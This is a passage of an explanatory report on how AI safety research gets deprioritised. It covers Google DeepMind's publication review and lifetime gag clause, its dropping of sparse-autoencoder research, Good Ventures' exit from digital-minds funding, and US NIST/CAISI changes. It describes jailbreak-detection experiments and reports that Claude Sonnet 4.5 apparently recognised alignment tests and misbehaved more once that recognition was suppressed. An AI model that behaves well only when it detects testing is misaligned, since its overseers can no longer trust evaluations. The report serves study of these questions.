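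The team's place in global affairs is a problem because staff there also lobby governments, and part of their job is to persuade officials that Google can be trusted. If the team finds that a new model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon, its managers face both a safety problem and a political one, and they may be tempted to avoid the political problem by keeping quiet about the danger. Distance from DeepMind could also make it harder for the team to test models early, while there is still time to change them.

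Darth Sahara reports that Google gave an assurance that publishing outside the company would remain important and supported. The reports also describe a transfer of staff rather than a cut, so it would be premature to call the move deprioritisation. That would change if the team lost its early access to models or if its papers stopped appearing. If the team published a finding that embarrassed Google while working under the new managers, that would be strong evidence in the company's favour.

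### A lifetime ban on criticism

The publication review covers what researchers write as employees. Some have also signed contracts that restrict what they may say about Google after they leave. On 3 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind staff in London were protesting against a non-disparagement clause that forbids them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. The newspaper had seen a contract and interviewed two current employees.

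The clause had become public on 21 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was not supposed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also resigned over military work, posted the wording of a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

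The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the contract an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, but that is different from a non-disparagement clause. A non-disclosure agreement protects secrets, and most companies have good reason to ask for one, whereas a non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism that contains no secrets. A former employee could break such a clause by saying that DeepMind's publicly reported embargo is bad for safety.

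Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 limits the clause by voiding any part of a worker's agreement that would prevent a "protected disclosure". Roughly, a disclosure is protected if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it points to a crime, another breach of the law, or a danger to health and safety. A researcher who revealed that Google was hiding a flaw that put users at risk might well be protected. One who revealed that Google had shelved a paper because it made Gemini look bad might not be, since companies are usually free not to publish. The law is therefore least helpful to researchers whose complaints would reveal that research had been deprioritised.

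Google first responded internally, when an executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson added that Google had recently removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, the spokesperson said, "We have always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google also said staff could take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

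This was a real concession, but it left the old contracts unchanged, and Google did not say whether it would amend them. The employees wanted legal certainty because a promise not to enforce a contract is easier to withdraw than a change to the contract. One of them doubted that a court would uphold the clause anyway, and concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Wilkins (2026) also quotes this remark in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

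The internal channels have a mixed record at best. Kirsch said he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed. Turner wrote that senior policy staff never replied to his proposal on military contracts, which Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, had passed on to them. Both men have quarrelled with Google in public, and neither complaint was about safety research. But the executive's promise came nine days after Liguori's BBC interview, which suggests that publicity worked faster than the formal disclosure.

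No one has reported Google suing a former researcher for criticism, and Liguori, Kirsch and Turner all spoke openly. But a researcher who had signed the clause and left DeepMind because it would not publish her work would have had reason to give newspapers a different explanation, or none. The publicly stated reasons for leaving may therefore understate the role of the publication rules, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

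## A research line dropped in public: sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

On 26 March 2025, eight safety researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving less priority to their main method, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break down the activity inside an AI model into parts that people may be able to understand. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Six days later, the Financial Times reported on the laboratory's publishing rules.

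The researchers belonged to DeepMind's interpretability team. In its first progress update, in 2024, the team said its two main goals were to build SAEs for larger models and to do basic research on how SAEs work. That July, Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of SAEs for free as Gemma Scope. The March 2025 decision therefore clearly lowered the priority of SAE research relative to the team's stated goals, but the researchers made that decision themselves and published their reasons.

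### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to spread each concept over many activations. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one idea that people can recognise, such as a question mark or a mention of violence.

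McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the equations. In slightly simpler notation, they are:

f = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + b

Here x is the list of n activations, and f is a list of M feature strengths, where M is much larger than n. The matrix E converts activations into feature strengths, D converts them back, and a and b are lists of constants. Each column of D is one entry in the dictionary. The function σ sets a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The output x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

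Training adjusts the matrices, constants and thresholds to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and reconstructed activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖f‖₀ is the number of features with a strength above zero and λ is the amount each one adds to the loss. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths instead of the count.

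Suppose λ is 0.1 and three features reconstruct the activations with an error of 0.5, so L is 0.8. A fourth feature that cut the error to 0.45 would raise L to 0.85, so training would discourage it. The dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 contain about 16,000 to a million features, but the SAEs use only about 10 to 150 at a time.

L does not measure whether a person can understand a feature, and nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the features with. So the team tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task.

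### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues tested how well SAEs could detect prompts that asked for help with something harmful, even if the prompt included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model past its safety training. They compared SAEs with a much simpler tool, the linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. An SAE probe works the same way but uses the strengths of a few SAE features instead of the activations.

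The team expected the linear probe to do at least as well as the SAE probe on prompts like those in the training data. They thought the SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

They ran the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that anyone can download. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different collections and included different jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in the text.

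The team scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, SAE probes did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

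Another experiment suggested part of the reason. The team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x, and measured how much worse it performed.

| Prompts | Linear probe on the activations | Loss with the original SAE's reconstruction | Loss after further training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.00087 | 0.0013 |
| Held back, but similar | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
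| Unfamiliar | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 would reduce the score on unfamiliar prompts from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe would then wrongly rank about one pair of prompts in 20, instead of one in 1,000. The SAE had probably lost information that helps to detect harm.

SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which also stopped the linear probe from relying on them. This made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, although the team thought it could have found the same clues with simpler methods.

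### From the result to a lower priority

Smith and colleagues found their experiment disheartening but did not think it justified a change of course by itself, and they also relied on similar work by others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets. It compared the results a researcher would get with and without SAE probes among the options, always picking the probe with the best validation score. With plenty of clean data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would be slightly worse than without SAE probes. SAE probes brought no consistent benefit when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled, and they often did worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets with unfamiliar test examples.

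In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe several promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare with, and admit that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" But their study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, because two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also wrote the DeepMind update, and Nanda runs the DeepMind team.

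Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for removing dangerous knowledge from models and for steering their behaviour. Some concepts were also missing from the features, and others were distorted. Nanda wrote on X that all this evidence together had changed his mind, and that his team disagreed about how much weight the harmful-intent test deserved.

The team's argument was about how best to use researchers' time. A full set of SAEs is expensive to train, and the field's large investment in them made most sense if they were going to transform interpretability. The team now thought this unlikely and suspected that the field had over-invested. It did not claim that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It couldn't tell which of their flaws could be fixed, and said it might return to them if it found an important and manageable research question or if others made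 significant progress on the main problems. In hindsight, the team was not sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

The researchers planned to study how further training changes a model, how models behave when trained to deceive, and how to interpret models that reason at length. By December 2025 they had adopted a more general policy of working on safety problems where they could test their progress. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains this policy. In it, the researchers also regret having judged their SAEs in 2024 mainly by reconstruction error and sparsity.

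In one of their examples, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in a set of alignment tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

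DeepMind's researchers moved to other safety research rather than to a product, so technical failure is a much more credible explanation for the shift than a lack of resources. Smith and colleagues gave no figures for the staff or compute involved, so outsiders don't know how large the shift was.

### Objections and later results

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE broke down a model's activations perfectly, a probe using a few of its features might still do no better on unfamiliar data. He thought it would be fairer to let people read the features' meanings and decide which ones the probe should use or ignore. Another reader pointed out that the linear probe was trained on labelled examples of what the researchers were looking for. The SAE had learned without labels, so its features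 might reflect the model's concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the researchers'.

These are good objections to the claim that SAEs fail to find a model's concepts. They are weaker objections to the decision to deprioritise SAEs, because the linear probe is still the better choice for detecting harmful prompts. Nanda replied roughly this way, arguing that a method with a practical justification should work on tasks people care about. Marks accepted much of the team's other evidence, though he thought some of it counted against interpretability in general.

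Other groups kept using SAEs and related methods. In the same month as DeepMind's update, Anthropic published two papers that used cross-layer transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025).

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) supported some of DeepMind's doubts. It tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The conference version reports that three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, at least on artificial data.

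Some researchers argued for continuing. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, and argues for improving sparse methods instead of abandoning them. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts, but consider them especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This would explain how an SAE could reveal the question-mark problem and still perform worse than the linear probe. As late as November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared standard SAEs with a modified version on four text-classification tasks.

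DeepMind itself continued to make SAEs. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for Google's Gemma 3 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. A team without chips could hardly have done this, which is further evidence that a lack of compute does not explain the team's change in priorities. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team said it had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hoped the tools would be useful to others. It had therefore continued, in part, with one of its two goals from 2024, building SAEs for larger models.

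### What outsiders could check

The update had eight named authors, who could answer questions and whose reputations would suffer if they had misreported the result. They described a specific test, stated what they had expected and gave the size of each dataset. Gemma 2 and the original SAEs were already public, so other researchers could run nearly the same experiment.

Outsiders could also check part of the timing. Kantamneni and colleagues had published their negative results in February, a month before DeepMind announced its decision, which makes it less likely that a manager chose to close the project and then looked for a technical excuse. They had also released their code, and a major conference later accepted their paper after peer review.

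The update was less complete than a good paper. Smith and colleagues showed the SAE probes' scores only in plots, without a table of exact values. Some of the unfamiliar prompts came from an internal Google dataset, so nobody outside Google could repeat the test exactly. But they published the work as informal notes because they did not think it suited a paper, and they might well have published nothing if they had held it to a paper's standard.

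Google's free Gemma Scope tools made it practical for other researchers to continue the work. A university group that disagreed with DeepMind would have struggled to train a full set of SAEs itself, but with Gemma Scope it could look for a better use of the method without asking Google for anything. Few researchers could continue a project if a company shelved it and kept the models, data and results private.

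### What the admission cost Google

Publishing this failure did Google little harm. Anthropic and many academics used the same research method, so the failure did not make Google look worse than its competitors, and no customer had bought an SAE. The update also contained good news for developers, since a simple, inexpensive probe had detected harmful prompts almost perfectly. The researchers also benefited, because a moderator of the forum LessWrong selected the post for wider attention and praised it for reporting negative results.

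The update posed some risk to Google's products, because it included a plot of how well various jailbreaks worked on Gemma. But most of those jailbreaks were already public, and Google's main chatbot is not built on Gemma.

DeepMind's publication reviewers therefore had little commercial reason to object to the SAE update, so its release is only weak evidence of how they treat less convenient findings. They would face a harder choice if the same researchers found that a safety monitor in Gemini was missing harmful prompts and wanted to publish its scores beside those of a competitor's monitor.

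## A philanthropic funder's withdrawal from digital minds research

In June 2024 the foundation Good Ventures withdrew from several fields of research for reasons that had little to do with results, unlike DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after testing them. One of the fields Good Ventures left was digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, such as suffering. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up Good Ventures to give away most of their fortune. Its main adviser, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), finds and assesses grants.

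Digital minds research is at the edge of AI safety research because it is mostly about harm that people might do to AI systems, not harm that AI systems might do to people, but there is some overlap. In an online discussion of the withdrawal, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers might one day pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, and that it would help to know what the systems want, if anything. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted this would work, arguing that an AI system would suspect a trick. Good Ventures continued its main AI safety grants, which have since grown a great deal.

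### What Good Ventures left

Good Ventures said that the sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants, and less than 10 percent of any one field. It also said it would stop expanding into new causes by default, because its leaders had to spend a lot of time on each new subject and rapid growth had "stretched us too thin". It told the affected grantees in advance and took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made.

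These sums were small by the foundation's standards. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists expenses of $377 million for 2024. Five percent of that would be about $19 million, shared among all the sub-causes. This is only a rough ceiling, since the couple may also have given through other channels.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave digital minds as an example in a forum post. Readers worked out from what grantees told them that the others included the welfare of wild animals, farmed shrimp and insects.

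Berger described digital minds as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore, so funding may have fallen very little from the previous year's grants. Researchers mainly lost the prospect of a funding programme, which makes the case closer to undone science than to a budget cut.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length under Berger's post. He argued mainly that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital", and that some grants used up a lot of them. For example, he already worried about retribution for his political work and did not want more burdens of that kind from causes he felt less sure about.

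He thought digital minds research would cost little but would encourage people to believe that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He said he was not arguing against the research itself. He hoped that another donor would pay for it and also explain and defend it.

He also described how a grant can cause trouble years later. In 2019 his organisation gave money to a group that went on to support Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him. He had once suggested giving a large sum to an independent body that would choose its own grants, but his team persuaded him that the public would hold him responsible for those too.

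One reader asked why digital minds research should take up more of the leaders' attention than technical AI safety, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying they weren't convinced. Moskovitz's comments partly support this. He wrote that the drawbacks were harder to accept when he lacked conviction, and that years of thought had not convinced him to fund insect welfare ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. But limited capacity and lack of conviction are compatible explanations, because a donor with little time will reasonably spend it on the causes he believes in most.

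Moskovitz excluded whole subjects instead of individual grants. He said he had first tried to be selective, but could not tell from a proposal which grants would cause problems later. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. Excluding a subject took much less of his time than checking every proposal, although it also ruled out projects he would not have objected to.

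### From the donor to the applicant

Open Philanthropy is formally independent, but in 2024 its grant officers could rarely pay for a project that Good Ventures would not fund, so they had to guess what Moskovitz would accept. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. According to Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said in a podcast that it was no longer enough for a good project to pose little risk to the donor's reputation. The risk had to be obviously low, because the officers had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

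Suppose a grant officer has ten unusual proposals, and Moskovitz would approve eight of them if he looked into the details. If he has time to discuss only two, he will fund two at most, and at least six that he would have approved will go unfunded without anyone having rejected them on their merits.

Applicants may also avoid subjects they expect a funder to refuse, just as DeepMind's researchers may avoid papers they expect reviewers to block. Habryka told Moskovitz that this was happening. Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it, and offered to try to reduce it. But he was relying on Habryka's impression of what people felt, which he trusted more than his own, and the exchange does not show how many proposals went unwritten.

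Habryka has said that Lightcone lost funding from Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral source. The podcast's hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and invited Open Philanthropy to record its own. Open Philanthropy declined but sent a written response.

In the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a listener objected that Habryka had reduced Moskovitz's reasons to reputation, when Moskovitz also seemed to feel morally responsible for what he funded and to find it draining to answer for projects he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had disputed particular readings of his comments but confirmed the broad picture. The listener is probably right about the motives, because Moskovitz repeatedly complained that people reduced everything he wrote to "PR risk". But Habryka's account of the grant officers doesn't depend on the motive, because officers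 who can't ask Moskovitz what he would object to have to guess, whatever his reasons.

Open Philanthropy had already answered similar criticism after the American election of November 2024. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, wrote that it rejected most proposals, for a wide variety of reasons, and that most of the guesses he had seen about particular rejections were wrong. His colleagues also advised more than 20 other donors, who had given tens of millions of dollars over the previous year to organisations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

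This answers part of the complaint, since an officer could take a proposal elsewhere. However, Muehlhauser also wrote that the other donors declined most of what his colleagues recommended. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Open Philanthropy put the share from other donors at about 15 percent in 2024, which implies about 85 percent for Good Ventures. Habryka's figure is higher partly because he gave Open Philanthropy only some of the credit for other donors' grants.

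Muehlhauser and Habryka also disagreed about work on AI policy with American conservatives, some of which Good Ventures did not want to fund. Muehlhauser said that other donors had millions of dollars available for it, but that his team had found too few promising projects despite years of searching. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy's earlier choices had kept it from meeting the people who could do such work. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because a grantmaker would receive few good proposals whether there were few good projects or the people who could run them had stopped applying.

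### What Rethink Priorities lost

Rethink Priorities, which researches animal welfare and digital minds among other subjects, gave the clearest account of the damage. Its documented losses were mainly in animal welfare. A few months after the decision, a representative wrote that Good Ventures had supported much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, had agreed to fund the insect research through 2026, but Rethink Priorities had no secure funding for its other projects in those areas.

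The representative believed Rethink Priorities had also lost significant funding for digital minds research, but called this speculative and gave no amount. The organisation had raised some replacement money, but without any long-term commitment.

Rethink Priorities kept some of its support. In *Rethink Priorities General Support 2024*, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2.1 million for several programmes, including the Worldview Investigations team. In 2025 that team developed a model that combines different theories of consciousness to assess digital systems, according to Rethink Priorities. So the research continued after the withdrawal. It may have been smaller or slower than it would have been with a dedicated programme, but nobody has published the budgets that would show whether it was.

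Other funders began supporting some of this research. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, launched a group of funders with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, describes fellowships for researchers, support for people moving into the field, and an open call for applied projects. Anthropic, a major developer, was also taking an interest by then. According to the same announcement, 22 of the 123 pages in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 4 were about whether the model might matter morally.

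Moskovitz had wanted other donors to step in, and in this field they did within a year. But researchers who needed new grants in the autumn of 2024 could not have known this would happen.

### The return in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding digital minds research. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of conservative AI policy work and a few smaller subjects, case by case. The exclusion had lasted about 15 months.

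Open Philanthropy did not say why Good Ventures had changed its mind. It had not yet decided which of its teams would handle the grants or whether to invite applications, and gave no budget. It also played down the news, saying its growing work with other donors made the change less important. *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of the year in the field, listed the foundation among new sources of funding, but said only that it "appears now open".

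A funder can stop supporting a subject faster than it can revive it, because Good Ventures could stop considering proposals at once, but a researcher who had moved to another subject might have a new job by October 2025. The announcement was also easy to miss, since Open Philanthropy made it in a comment under the original 2024 post. People who wanted to enter the field in 2026 could at least apply to Longview Philanthropy, which ran another call for research on digital minds until 24 July, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

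Relations with Habryka, one of the foundation's main critics, also seem to have improved. Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grant programme Habryka announced in 2026.

### Depending on one donor

Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures a "structural risk" when he announced the withdrawal. One couple's limited time was enough to close off the largest source of money for digital minds research. In a field with ten donors of similar size, researchers could apply to the other nine if one lost interest in their subject. Moskovitz said that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors rather than from his board seat, which he would be happy to give up.

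AI safety researchers had already lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had started making grants only that year. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's bankruptcy administrators later tried to recover money from some grantees.

The Future Fund's collapse was a much harsher loss than Good Ventures' withdrawal from a few subjects in 2024, because the Future Fund's grantees lost their funder within days, whatever they worked on. The Future Fund had not deprioritised their research, since nobody there had decided it mattered less. But the collapse left the field more dependent on Good Ventures. Moskovitz wrote that FTX had made it feel as if a wider group of donors was forming, and that he became "quite fixated" on the problem once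 FTX was gone.

Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for part of this dependence. He had worked for years on grant programmes meant to bring in other donors, and said Open Philanthropy's staff had declined to fund the programmes and discouraged him from continuing. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

By 2026 the money was becoming less concentrated. A list of AI safety funders compiled that summer gives these figures for the larger ones:

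| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Five smaller funders | $51 million | $80 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share of the total | 74% | 56% |

The figures are rough because the list counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants for 2025, may count some money twice, and relies on plans and estimates for 2026. Still, it suggests that the field is growing quickly and that Coefficient Giving's share is falling, even as its grants more than double. Coefficient Giving also depends somewhat less on Good Ventures. It directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which more than $200 million came from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

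However, a fall in AI valuations could reduce several figures in the table at once. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Chen suspects that other big donors are also exposed to AI.

### Too few grant officers

Mainstream safety research had a different problem. Good Ventures wanted to fund it, but Open Philanthropy lacked the staff to find and assess enough projects. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety in 2024, a pace Berger later called too slow. Open Philanthropy explained that it had struggled to hire qualified senior people and had failed to find an experienced outsider to run the technical grants. It had also been disappointed by the results of earlier grants, and had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety experiments more useful.

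In early 2025 Coefficient Giving published a detailed call for research proposals and simplified how it approved them. By its own account, its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, which is among the clearest cases of resources moving towards safety. The $111 million increase was several times the rough ceiling of $19 million for all the sub-causes that Good Ventures had left. Slow hiring in 2024 therefore probably held back more safety research than excluding digital minds did, although it attracted far less anger.

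The shortage continued as the budget grew. Coefficient Giving had about 70 staff working on AI safety, according to the 2026 list of funders. If the same number of staff had to spend $1 billion a year instead of $400 million, each would handle about $14 million instead of about $6 million. In a recruitment notice that May, the organisation's AI teams wrote that a new grant officer would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If they hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. They had extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

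Hiring is difficult partly because AI companies want the same people. Coefficient Giving says that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large developer, and that it can't match that pay.

The shortage also affects which projects get funded. Officers can choose among proposals that arrive, renew the grants of successful organisations, or look for a founder and help start something new. Starting an organisation takes the most staff time per dollar spent, but the AI teams thought it was the best way to fill gaps that no good proposals had addressed. They shifted towards it as they came to expect powerful AI sooner. They closed an open call for proposals to free staff for this work, though they said they would have preferred to keep the call open.

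Closing the call may well be good for safety if the new organisations succeed, but it leaves researchers with unexpected ideas and no contacts at Coefficient Giving one less way to apply. Berger seems aware of this danger, since he warns in his letter against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors. He also warns that the emphasis on new organisations might keep AI grants from rising dramatically in 2026, which makes the forecast of $1 billion less certain.

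Some readers doubted that a staff shortage could explain the unspent money. One, who sometimes assesses grants for the smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund, said he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. That fund hires temporary assessors, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He could not see why Coefficient Giving didn't do the same.

Coefficient Giving replied that some of these organisations wanted money from other donors, that others could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and that some were waiting for a grant officer to review them. Only the last group is evidence of a staff shortage, since the first wanted to avoid depending on one funder and the second didn't meet the standard. Coefficient Giving did not say how many organisations were in each group, so outsiders can't tell how much more safety research it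 would have funded with more grant officers.

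## Government funders in the United States and Britain

Governments can redirect safety research by changing a public body's official purpose, its budget or its agreements with outside researchers. Since early 2025 the United States and Britain have both removed the word "safety" from the name of their main AI testing body, but renaming a body does not always change what it studies or how much money it gets.

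A hypothetical government laboratory has 50 researchers. Ten study whether AI systems treat some groups unfairly, and 40 study whether AI could help someone attack a power station. A minister announces that the laboratory will now concentrate on national security, and its managers reassign the ten to the power station research. The budget and the number of safety researchers stay the same, but the research on unfair treatment ends. If all 50 had already been studying attacks on power stations, the announcement would have changed only the description of the laboratory's work.

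### A new agreement for NIST's partners

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST also formed a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to work on measuring AI safety. In early 2025 the institute expected cuts from DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss. They still had their jobs in March, partly because members of Congress had objected, according to Axios (2025).

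That month Wired reported that NIST had changed the research agreement for its partners. The article, reposted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, says the new version left "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" out of the skills NIST expected. NIST also asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", and the agreement no longer mentioned tools for labelling AI-generated content or tracing its origin. B&T reported that the earlier version had encouraged partners to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth.

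Federal laboratories can share staff and equipment with outside partners under this kind of agreement but cannot pay them, so no one lost a grant because of the new wording. The wording may have influenced what partners offered to work on, but outsiders can't tell how much because NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out.

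In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name too, to reflect what it called "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). However, one of the consortium's six new task groups covers risks and impacts, and another covers the bias and limitations of generative tools. Bias therefore remained an official topic, although the word could mean racial discrimination, political slant or both.

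### Which biases to study

Giving his reasons in July 2025, President Trump said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. In his AI Action Plan, Trump told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in slides from March 2026.

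A critic in Tech Policy Press argued that the plan removed scientific and technical foundations from federal AI policy and redefined neutrality "through a political lens" instead of achieving it.

This is partly a disagreement about values. Researchers can measure whether a model rates identical job applications differently when the applicant's name changes, or whether it criticises one party more than another, but no measurement can show which result should worry the government more, or what a fair answer to a political question would be.

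The Trump administration does support some research on bias. The Action Plan asked NIST to test whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* then found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. The administration evidently accepts that a model's slant can be measured and can do harm, so it disagrees with its critics mainly about which slants deserve public money.

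### From safety to standards and innovation

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

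Companies worked with the institute voluntarily and did not have to follow its advice, so it is unclear which of its standards had limited anyone. Lutnick had been full of praise for NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing a few months earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

CAISI's new remit kept much of the work that safety researchers cared about. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and test AI for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign models, track international competition, and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The remit does not mention fairness or harm to users.

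MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) sees a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Both are partly right, because CAISI kept its testing work but added, or at least gave more prominence to, work that helps American companies compete.

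In the March 2026 slides, NIST gives CAISI five areas of focus: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Some of CAISI's testing is directly about adoption, including planned evaluations that would lower barriers to using AI in healthcare, education and finance.

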